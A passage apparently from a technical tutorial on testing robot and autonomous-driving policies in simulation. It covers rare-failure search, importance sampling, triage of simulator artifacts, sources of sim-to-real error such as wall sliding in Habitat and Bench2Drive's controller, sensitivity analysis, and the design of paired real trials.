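where $x_t$ is the event it chooses and $s_t$ the current situation. This is close to zero for a likely event and very negative for an unlikely one. If the episode ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Three nudges of the glass with a probability of 1 in 10 each, or 1 in 1,000 together, would beat a single shove with a probability of 1 in 5,000. Without this reward, the search might return only bizarre failures, such as someone throwing the glass at the arm.

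*Monte Carlo tree search* is one way to find good sequences. It extends a promising sequence by one event, simulates the rest of the episode, and uses the outcome to update its estimate of how promising each earlier event was.

A tester can also train a second policy, a *learned adversary*, to control the other actors and make the tested policy fail. The adversary chooses each action based on the current situation, so it can respond to what the tested policy does. This helps in long episodes with a lot of randomness. But training takes many episodes and can be unstable, especially when failures are rare.

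Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained an adversary to make a driverless car crash on a simulated three-lane motorway. The adversary controlled the eight cars nearest to the driverless car. Every tenth of a second, it could make each of them change lanes or set its acceleration to one of 31 values, and it earned a reward only if the driverless car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost all of the training data came from moments when no crash was about to happen. The researchers discarded those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joined the remaining ones together. The adversary then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars surrounded the driverless car and left it nowhere to go.

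A crash that no driver could have avoided is weak evidence about the tested policy. Corso and colleagues mention a study that penalised adversaries for breaking traffic rules, which removes some of these cases.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, since there may be no failures or the algorithm may be bad at finding them. The reviewer could try the same search on a version of the arm with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

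### Estimating the rate with importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often than they naturally occur and gives each one less weight in the average. Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of scenario $x$, $s(x)$ the probability with which the tester samples it, and $F_i$ equal to 1 if the policy fails in the $i$-th scenario and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

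$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,F_i.$$

The estimate is correct on average as long as every scenario in which the policy can fail has some chance of selection.

In the invented example, suppose a wet glass stands next to the box in 1 of every 1,000 kitchens, and the arm breaks it 1% of the time. In all other kitchens, which we can call ordinary, the arm never breaks a glass. The overall rate is then 1 in 100,000. The reviewer runs 20,000 episodes, half of them with a wet glass. Each wet-glass episode gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. She can expect about 100 broken glasses, which give

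$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{20{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The relative standard error is about 10%, as it was with 10 million ordinary samples, so she has cut the number of episodes by a factor of 500.

Suppose the arm also breaks a glass in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary kitchens, for a reason the reviewer hasn't thought of. The true overall rate is then about 2 in 100,000. Her 10,000 ordinary episodes have about a 10% chance of including at least one of these failures. If one occurs, its weight is $0.999/0.5$, or about 2, which is a thousand times the weight of a wet-glass failure.

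| | Failures | Weight of each | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-glass kitchens | 100 | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ordinary kitchens | 1 | 1.998 | 10 in 100,000 |
| Total | 101 | | 11 in 100,000 |

A single failure has made the estimate more than five times too high. Nine tests in ten have no such failure, and their estimates are about half the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but she runs only one.

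Corso and colleagues recommend checking for large weights, or for an effective sample size that is small compared with the actual one. For weighted failures, the effective number is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 101 failures in the table, it is only about 1.2, which is a clear warning. But when no ordinary kitchen produces a failure, all the weights are equal and the check detects no problem, even though the estimate is only half the true rate.

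A tester can sample some of the likely failures too rarely, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls *under-coverage*. That paper estimates how often a language model produces a harmful answer to a given prompt, so its "scenarios" are the possible continuations of the prompt.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a *defensive mixture* to bound the weights. The tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the scenarios from the natural distribution and the rest from a sampler aimed at failures, so no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. If only 1% of the reviewer's 20,000 episodes had been in ordinary kitchens, one failure there would have had a weight of about 100 and raised the estimate to about 1 in 200. Limiting the weights to 2 avoids an error of that size, but a failure with that weight still counts as much as 1,000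 failures with a weight of 0.002. The reviewer still has to find out what went wrong in the ordinary kitchen and sample similar kitchens more often.

Testers usually don't know in advance which scenarios are dangerous, so several methods learn this during the test. The *cross-entropy method* starts with a sampler close to the natural distribution, keeps the scenarios that came closest to failure, and adjusts the sampler to produce more like them. *Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into more common events. For the invented arm, these might be passing within 10, 5, 3 and 1 centimetres of the glass, and finally breaking it. If each event occurs in one in ten of the episodes that reached the previous one, the overall rate is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. At each level, the tester starts from the scenarios that got that far and varies them slightly. The method works poorly if the arm breaks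 glasses in some other way, such as by dropping them, because distance to the glass then doesn't predict the failure.

Newer methods train neural networks to generate scenarios in which failure is likely, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) lists several. For learned policies, Corso and colleagues describe another shortcut, which uses the failures of earlier versions from the same training run to learn which scenarios to test. Those versions tend to fail more often but in related ways.

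### Speeding up driving tests

Feng and colleagues combined a learned adversary with importance sampling. In their test, the surrounding cars normally behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in. Each time step has a ratio, the natural probability of the cars' actions divided by their probability in the test, and an episode's weight is the product of these ratios. Only a few steps involve an adversarial move, which helps keep the product from growing too large. Training penalizes the network for each crash, more heavily when the crash's weight is larger, so the network learns to avoid the large weights that make an estimate unreliable.

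The researchers compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Plain sampling | With the network | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
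| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The reduction factors exclude the episodes used to train the network and cover only test episodes. On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to simulated traffic. The plain-sampling figures for the tracks must have been calculated, since nobody could run 25 million track tests.

The best evidence that the weighting works comes from the two-lane motorway, where the researchers also ran about 234 million episodes without adversarial traffic. The driverless car crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million of those, and in about 1 in 310 episodes with adversarial traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash and the severity of the crashes agreed within the precision of the test. The track estimates have no comparable check, and 156 tests could easily miss a rare failure with a large weight.

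The study also found under-coverage when the network learned from data generated with its own current settings. The network caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate, so a tester can't judge a sampler by how many failures it produces. The researchers fixed the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule.

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported a larger test of Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They ran about 3,500 simulated laps of a test route with junctions and roundabouts, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Several of the same researchers worked on the 2023 study, so this is not an independent check of its method. A crash rate this high is also easy to estimate, because about 10,000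 miles of plain simulated driving would produce some 30 crashes, enough for the precision in the table above. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles to produce as many.

The tests were more informative about Autoware's faults. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. The car also stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

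### How much the rate depends on the weights

Failures found by search don't give a failure rate. The raw crash rate in Feng and colleagues' adversarial traffic was about 20,000 times the natural rate. They could correct for this by reweighting the results because they knew the probability of every action in both kinds of traffic. Most search algorithms choose each scenario based on earlier results, without a known sampling probability, so a tester can't reweight the failures afterwards. She can still use them to define a dangerous situation, such as a wet glass next to the box. She then estimates from separate data how often that situation occurs, and from fresh random episodes how often the arm fails in it. Multiplying the two estimates gives that situation's contribution to the overall failure rate, which also includes failures in other situations.

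The natural probabilities are estimates, even where the sampling probabilities are known. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that an explicit model of the natural probabilities is rarely available in realistic testing of autonomous systems. If wet glasses stand next to the box in 1 in 500 kitchens rather than 1 in 1,000, their contribution to the failure rate doubles. In driving tests, small errors can also compound over the steps of an episode. If the estimated natural probabilities of ten successive actions are each 10% too low, the episode's weight is about a third of what it should be.

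One response is to adjust the traffic model until it reproduces real crash statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle. They then repeatedly adjusted the frequency of different human errors to bring the mix of crash types closer to the real one. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. This agreement is reassuring, but it is not an independent test, because the model was adjusted to match crash statistics. It also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

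With importance sampling, if the reviewer has saved each failure with its sampling probability, she can recalculate the failure rate under different assumptions about the natural probabilities without running more episodes. For example, if the share of kitchens with wet glasses next to the box could be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, those glasses contribute 0.5 to 2 broken glasses per 100,000 episodes. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single rate with a narrow confidence interval.

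### Checking whether the failures are real

A search algorithm gets the same reward whether a glass breaks because the robot arm hit it or because the simulator computed the contact wrongly. A disproportionate share of the failures it finds may therefore come from simulator faults, much as a policy can learn to exploit those faults during training. The reviewer has to separate the real failures from the artificial ones, which is called *triage*.

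She can start by replaying each failure from its saved seed and watching it. Objects that pass through each other or fly off at impossible speeds suggest a fault in the physics. Next, she can vary the scenario slightly. A failure that disappears when the glass moves by a tenth of a millimetre may be a numerical artifact, though some real failures are also that sensitive. She can then rerun the remaining failures in a second simulator with a different physics engine. If the glass breaks there too, the first engine is less likely to be at fault, but both simulators may share the same wrong friction value. If it doesn't break, she still has to find out which simulator is right.

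The most important failures need a physical test. On a track, testers can replace people and other cars with dummies. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over in a collision. They tested the Autoware car with simulated traffic and saw various crashes, as they had in simulation, so errors in the simulated vehicle's physics are a less likely explanation. But they gave the software the exact positions of the surrounding vehicles instead of making it detect them, so the test couldn't confirm or rule out failures of perception. It also couldn't measure how often real drivers would behave like the simulated ones. For the fault in the roundabout, the developers' successful fix is better evidence than the track test that the problem was in Autoware.

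A reviewer who is short of time should check the failures with the largest weights first. In the table of broken glasses, the one failure in an ordinary kitchen accounts for ten elevenths of the estimate. If that failure is a simulator fault, the estimate falls from 11 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Removing false failures can only lower the estimate, but the simulator may also show successes where the real arm would break the glass, for example because simulated glasses are too hard to tip over. She will miss these episodes if she examines only failures, so she should also repeat some of the successes in the real world, especially the near misses.

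## How simulators misrepresent the real world

Every simulator has errors, so the reviewer has to find out which ones changed a score before dismissing it. If simulated worktops are too slippery, the score will be wrong for an arm that drags a mug towards itself before gripping it, but may be right for an arm that lifts the mug from above.

Let $R(\theta)$ be a policy's simulated success rate when some feature, such as friction, has the value $\theta$. For a small error in that feature,

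$$R(\theta_{\text{real}}) - R(\theta_{\text{sim}}) \approx R'(\theta_{\text{sim}})\,(\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{sim}}).$$

When a simulator gets a feature of the world wrong, the error in a policy's score is roughly the error in that feature multiplied by how strongly the policy's success depends on the feature. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces the features that affect the result being measured, so a simulator's fidelity depends on the policy and the question as well as on the simulator. For example, SimFoundry's scores on its harder tasks were useful for comparing policies but far too low to check a policy's success rate.

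### Sliding along walls

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine policies that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a real room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles to make a copy of it in the simulator Habitat. They then ran every policy three times on each of 15 routes, both in the room and in the copy. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

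Much of the disagreement came from collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall and kept going, and policies had learned to shorten their routes by sliding around corners. The real robot stopped on contact. The path score, which rewards reaching the goal by a short route, added to the problem because Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end. A slide around a corner therefore counted as a shortcut through the wall, and some paths were scored as shorter than the shortest possible path.

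When the researchers turned sliding off in the simulated test, the correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success rates and from 0.603 to 0.875 for path scores. The simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by path score, down from 9. On a scale from 0 to 1, the published simulated path scores went from about 0.10 too high on average to about 0.05 too low. One policy still scored 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 in reality.

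The researchers had tried 22 combinations of sliding and random movement error, and picked the one with the highest correlation for these nine policies in this room. The agreement would probably be somewhat lower for other policies and rooms. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) notes that many physics simulators enable sliding by default, but disables it in its own experiments because of these results. Sliding can be useful in a game because it makes movement smoother for the player, but it can be a serious fault in a simulator used to test policies.

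### Images and sensors

Simulated images can differ from real ones in colour, lighting, blur and noise, and learned video models can invent objects. A policy may respond to differences that a person would hardly notice. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied three robot tasks: packing a plush toy into a small box, threading a rope into a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. *Gaussian splatting* represents a scanned scene as many small coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from any viewpoint.

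The researchers scanned the scenes with a phone, but the policies had learned from the robot's cameras, which reproduce colours differently. To correct for this, they photographed the scenes with the robot's cameras, rendered the same views in the simulator, and fitted a formula that converts the phone's colours into the robot's. They then tested the simulator without this conversion and, separately, with less accurate physics. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates across saved versions of four policies.

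| Task | Full simulator | Without colour conversion | With less accurate physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the toy | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 |
| Threading the rope | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 |
| Pushing the block | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 |

For the block, changing the friction made almost no difference, while the wrong colours reduced the correlation by more than 40%. For the toy, the physics mattered more. These results are good evidence that how much an error matters depends on the task, though a larger friction error might have mattered for the block too. Each success rate also comes from only 16 to 27 trials.

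A simulator can also supply information that real sensors can't. Simulated robots in Habitat receive their exact position. In the real room, position estimates from the robot's wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm on average, but the task required the robot to stop within 20 cm of the goal. Kadian and colleagues had to add a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to reduce the error to about 7 cm. They also chose tall cardboard boxes as obstacles, because tables and chairs have only narrow supports at the height of the laser. Neither problem would have shown up in a simulated test with perfect positions.

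### Contact, friction and soft objects

A physics engine computes motion in small time steps and uses simplified rules for what happens when objects touch. Small errors in these rules can change whether a grasp succeeds. A gripper holds a mug by friction over a few square centimetres, so if the simulated friction is slightly too low, the mug slips. Soft objects are even harder to simulate because each part can bend or stretch separately.

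Zhang and colleagues modelled the toy and the rope as many small masses joined by springs. They set the springs' stiffness by matching the simulated motion to a video of a person handling the object. In the version with less accurate physics, all the springs had the same stiffness. In some runs of that version, the toy's limbs no longer fitted into the box and the rope failed to enter the clip. For comparison, they built the tasks in IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator, where they had to model the rope as a chain of links. This gave a correlation of only 0.237, and they couldn't get the plush toy to behave stably.

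To separate physics errors from image errors, they took the robot's commands from real episodes and replayed them in the simulator from the same starting states.

| Task | Episodes | Real successes | Successes in replay | Episodes with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the toy | 300 | 131 | 143 | 62 |
| Threading the rope | 405 | 300 | 304 | 52 |
| Pushing the block | 192 | 80 | 64 | 18 |

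For the rope, the two success rates differ by one percentage point, but 13% of the episodes ended differently in replay. False successes and false failures nearly cancelled out, but they might not with another policy or other starting positions. For the block, 17 of the 18 errors were real successes that failed in replay. The researchers suspect that slightly wrong friction and small differences in the starting position caused these errors.

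The hypothetical reviewer could run the same check if the company has recorded the arm's commands in real kitchens. The check may exaggerate the disagreement between the simulator and those kitchens, because replayed commands can't correct for a slip the way the policy would.

### Delay, actuators and control software

Suppose the invented arm moves at 50 cm per second, and 0.1 seconds pass between taking an image and acting on it. It travels 5 cm in that time, enough to knock over a mug. A simulator that carries out every command immediately would show the arm stopping in the right place. Delay can also make an arm swing back and forth, because it keeps correcting errors it has already corrected. A slower arm would have much less trouble with the same delay.

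Motors also don't follow commands exactly. For *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues commanded Spot, a four-legged robot, to move at random velocities and measured its actual velocity, collecting 6,000 samples. They then trained new navigation policies, adding random errors based on these measurements. On the real robot, the path score rose from about 83% to 88% or 89%. The policies trained without these errors had also reached the goal every time, so the success rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

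Some errors come from the software between the policy and the machine it controls. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used driving benchmark built on the CARLA simulator. Most of the models tested on Bench2Drive plan a path, which the benchmark's controller turns into steering. The paper found that the controller often ignored the planned path and steered towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames.

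They removed this behaviour and retested two well-known models on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, and its successful routes from three to none. VAD's score stayed at 52. The two models had looked about equally good with the original controller because it had done much of UniAD's driving. They also tested a program that ignores the cameras and drives towards the next route point at a constant speed, and it scored 49. Testing such a simple baseline takes little work, and a baseline score this close to the models' scores shows that the test is a poor measure of their driving.

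The benchmark also gave the models unfamiliar inputs. In the training data, the next route point was usually about 5 m ahead, but in the test it was roughly ten times as far away and moved in sudden jumps. After the researchers corrected this as well, UniAD's score rose to 26 and VAD's to 59.

### Traffic that doesn't react

nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic, tests planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in three ways. The open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took. In the closed-loop tests, the planner drives the car and gets a score for safety, progress and comfort. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow a rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration to

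$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ its target gap and $a$ its maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ controls how quickly the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. The car slows down for a vehicle ahead, but the rule has no term that makes it yield to one coming from the side.

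*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) found that its open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked planners in nearly opposite orders.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
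| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Recorded human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score of any planner, receives no information about other vehicles. It can still predict a human's path well, because drivers mostly follow their lane at a steady speed. But its small errors accumulated in the closed-loop test until the car left the road. This can't happen in an open-loop test, because the car always stays on the recorded path. A planner's open-loop score also falls if it chooses a different lane from the human driver, even if both lanes are safe.

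Closed-loop tests with replayed traffic allow errors to accumulate, but the recorded cars don't react, so planners that rely on others to yield can score too low. Traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does react, but not necessarily as people would. The recorded human drive scored 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 in IDM traffic, because the simulated cars moved differently from the real ones and the recorded driver couldn't respond.

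Simulated traffic that follows a simple rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), may also favour planners that follow the same rule. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage as a planner when the surrounding cars also use it. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with a model trained on recorded driving, and the ranking of planners on a set of hard scenarios changed.

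| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rule-based) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

On ordinary scenarios, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid kept the top two places. The learned traffic resembles recorded traffic more closely, for example in how often vehicles come close to colliding. The recorded human drive's score on the hard set also rose from 69 to 86, though part of the rise may come from the vehicles that interact least with the tested car, which still replay their recordings. But Peng and colleagues didn't test the planners on real roads, so their results don't show whether the new ranking is more accurate. Learned planners may now have an unfair advantage of their own, since they and the traffic both imitate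 recorded drivers.

The effect of the traffic model also depends on how a planner was trained. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion-Planner's score dropped from 90 with replayed traffic to 83 with IDM traffic. CaRL's planner, which learned by trial and error in simulation, scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM traffic.

Newer open-loop tests check whether a planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, instead of only measuring its distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between such scores and closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, based on published results for eight methods. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some rankings still reverse, and recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with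 reactive traffic. Agreement between two simulated tests is also weak evidence about real roads, particularly when Bench2Drive's controller did some of the steering.

### Starting states and success measures

A simulated episode usually starts from a clean reset, with the arm folded and every object at rest. In a real kitchen, the arm might start wherever its last job ended, perhaps with a wet gripper. Even when a tester tries to use the same starting state in simulation and in reality, small differences can look like errors in the simulator's physics. To reduce these differences, Zhang and colleagues laid an image of the simulated starting state over the live camera picture, and an operator moved the real objects until the two matched.

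The real and simulated trials needed separate definitions of success. In real trials, a person checked that no part of the toy stuck out of the box. The simulator counted a success if the box contained more than 3,050 of the toy's 3,095 simulated points for long enough near the end of the episode. A simulated trial could therefore count as a success with the tip of a paw sticking out.

A more serious flaw was that Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded models for getting stuck. The score divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, turning and similar measures stay within limits, so a stationary car always passes. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the time the car spent standing still. When they scored comfort per metre driven and corrected several programming errors, the correlation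 fell to 0.06.

### Realism in training and in testing

A less realistic simulator can produce a better policy. Truong and colleagues trained navigation policies for three different legged robots in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated joint and contact forces 240 times a second. The simple kind ignored the legs and moved the robot once a second, directly to where its commanded velocity would take it. After equal training time on the same hardware, the policies from the simple simulation generally did better, even in tests with detailed physics.

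On a real Spot robot, policies trained in the simple simulation succeeded in all 15 runs, while those trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40% and about 67%. One reason was that the simple simulation ran faster, which gave its policies about ten times as much experience. The other was that the policies trained in detailed simulators overfit to the simulated physics. For one robot, policies trained with detailed physics in Habitat succeeded 50% of the time there but only 22% of the time in a second simulator, iGibson, even though both use the same physics engine.

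These results don't support using crude simulators for testing. The approach worked because Spot comes with a reliable controller that handles the walking, so the policy only had to choose a direction and speed. The researchers say that tasks such as manipulating objects with fingers still need detailed physics.

*Domain randomisation* is another way to keep a policy from depending on a simulator's particular errors. Instead of one value for friction, mass, lighting or delay, each training episode uses new values $\theta$ from a chosen distribution $P$. Training then looks for the policy with the best average score:

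$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[R_{\text{sim}}(\pi, \theta)\big].$$

If the invented arm trains with both slippery and rough mugs, it has to learn a grip that works for both, and real mugs may fall in between. The ranges have to be wide enough to include real conditions, but very wide ranges can make a policy slow or overcautious. Randomisation can't help with anything the simulator leaves out, such as steam on the camera lens.

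Kadian and colleagues found some evidence that training with random movement error helps policies in the real world. They trained policies with three kinds of camera input and either no movement error or one of two levels of it. With each kind of input, the policy trained with the higher level had a better real path score than the one trained with the lower level, for example 0.74 instead of 0.59 with a depth camera. But among policies that used ordinary colour images, the best one had trained with no movement error. They trained only one policy per setting, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of these results. Random movement error can also make a simulated test less accurate, even if it helps in training. The simulator agreed best with reality when the tests had no such error, possibly because the error model didn't match the real robot.

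Randomly varying a feature during training doesn't guarantee that a policy will ignore it. Zhang and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training images, yet the wrong colours still reduced the agreement between simulated and real results.

A tester can also adapt the policy to the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real trials on nine tabletop tasks, using five vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The tests varied the images, the layout, the instructions or the objects. REALM's rankings of the policies matched the real ones most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, which had no tests with new objects.

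The results behind these averages differ widely. VLA-Arena ranked the policies exactly as the real trials did when the instructions changed, but its ranking had zero correlation with the real one when the images changed. In the real trials, new objects were the most harmful change. REALM showed this too, but in VLA-Arena layout changes were the most harmful.

The researchers then trained the policies further on demonstrations from REALM, which raised the average rank correlation to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulated results were a worse guide to which changes hurt the policies than they had been without the extra training, probably because the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks. The rankings are uncertain because each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change. The study also compares whole simulators that differ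 in many ways, so it can't show whether better images or better physics would help more. The extra training would also leave the invented reviewer testing a different policy from the one the company sells.

### Varying the uncertain parameters

The reviewer often won't know the true friction or delay, but she can find out whether the uncertainty matters. In a *sensitivity analysis*, she runs the same policy in the same kitchens while changing the simulator's uncertain parameters within plausible ranges. Using the same kitchens each time makes the differences more precise, as it does when comparing two policies. Suppose the invented arm succeeds in 93% of kitchens with the default settings, and she gets these results:

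| Parameter | Range | Success at low end | Success at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.4 to 0.8 | 84% | 95% |
| Delay | 20 to 100 ms | 94% | 91% |
| Object mass | 20% below to 20% above default | 94% | 93% |
| Lamp brightness | half to double | 92% | 93% |

Only friction lowers the score below the claimed 90%. Over this range, an error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient changes the score by nearly three points on average. The reviewer should therefore measure the friction of real objects before working on better lighting. If the measurements narrow the range to 0.6–0.7, and the arm scores well above 90% throughout it, uncertainty about friction is no longer a reason to doubt the claim.

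She also has to vary the parameters together. A long delay may do little harm when the grip is firm, and low friction may do less harm when the arm reacts quickly, but a long delay combined with low friction could reduce success to 75%. Testing random combinations of all four parameters would reveal this, as would a pairwise set like the one she used for kitchens.

Some errors are in a simulator's rules or shapes rather than in its adjustable numbers. Varying friction in Habitat would not necessarily have exposed the sliding problem, because the fault was in how the simulator handled collisions. Kadian and colleagues found it by examining the policies' behaviour, then switched the rule off and compared the results. They also deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned room, and the correlation with reality dropped by 23%. Testing in a second simulator can also expose such faults.

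A stable score shows only that the parameters the reviewer varied don't matter much within the ranges she chose. The analysis also applies only to the policy she tested. If the company retrains the arm, the new policy may depend on something that didn't affect the old one, so the reviewer should repeat the analysis.

The table lists conditions under which a simulated score should not be applied to real kitchens or roads, and how to recognise each one.

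| Condition | Sign |
|---|---|
| The policy exploits a simulator error | It takes impossible shortcuts, or its success collapses when the tester changes one rule |
| The images differ in a way that affects the policy | It acts differently on a real photograph and a simulated image of the same scene |
| Contact or softness is wrong | Replayed real commands often end differently, especially if most errors go the same way |
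| The simulator leaves out delay or motor errors | The score falls when the tester adds realistic values |
| The test software does part of the policy's job | A program that ignores the cameras scores nearly as well |
| Other actors don't react realistically | Rankings change between replayed and reactive traffic, or a recorded human drive scores badly |
| The traffic follows the same rule as the planner | The planner loses its lead when the traffic model changes |
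| Starting states don't match | Overlaid images of the real and simulated scenes show objects in different places |
| The success measure is different | People watching the episodes disagree with the automatic score, or doing nothing earns points |
| An uncertain parameter decides the result | The score crosses the claimed threshold within the parameter's plausible range |
| The tester tuned the simulator on the same policies and scenes | Agreement with reality drops for new policies or scenes |

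## Checking the simulator against paired real trials

A sensitivity analysis shows which simulator errors could change a score, but only real trials can show whether the score is right. In a *paired trial*, the same policy runs in a real situation and in a simulation of it. The usual check is to run several policies through a set of paired trials and see whether those that do better in simulation also do better in reality.

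### Designing the trials

Suppose the reviewer sets up 20 worktops in a test kitchen and builds a simulated copy of each. She needs several policies, so she collects the company's current one, a few earlier versions, and some from other developers that can control the same arm.

These policies should range from poor to good, because chance variation can hide a relationship between scores that are close together. With 20 real trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error $e$ of about 11 percentage points. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates. Even if the simulator gave every policy its exact true rate, the correlation with the measured real rates would be only about

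$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}}.$$

This is 0.91 if $\sigma$ is 25 points and 0.41 if it is 5. Adding earlier versions of the company's policy is an easy way to widen the range, but they probably share many of its weaknesses, so she shouldn't rely on them alone.

The simulated tests also have to match the real ones, starting with the position of every object. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing networks for robots. Their scores on a general simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with their real scores, so networks that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. When the simulations mirrored the real tests, the correlation was 0.895.

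Next, the reviewer sets one scoring rule for real and simulated trials. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026), an operator judged each real trial by a written rubric, and a program checked the positions of the simulated objects for the same end result. Real and simulated trials had the same time limit.

The people who run the simulation and the people who run the real trials shouldn't know each other's results. An operator who knows that a policy scored 95% in simulation may count a borderline trial as a success, and a programmer who knows the real scores may keep adjusting the simulator's friction until the simulated scores match. The reviewer can avoid both problems by storing the simulated results first, then having someone who hasn't seen them run the real trials in random order, without knowing which policy is being tested.

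An evaluator who needs to tune the simulator should tune it with some of the policies and check it with the others. These held-out policies serve the same purpose as held-out scenarios when testing a policy.

### Three measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated score, and $N$ the number of policies. The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

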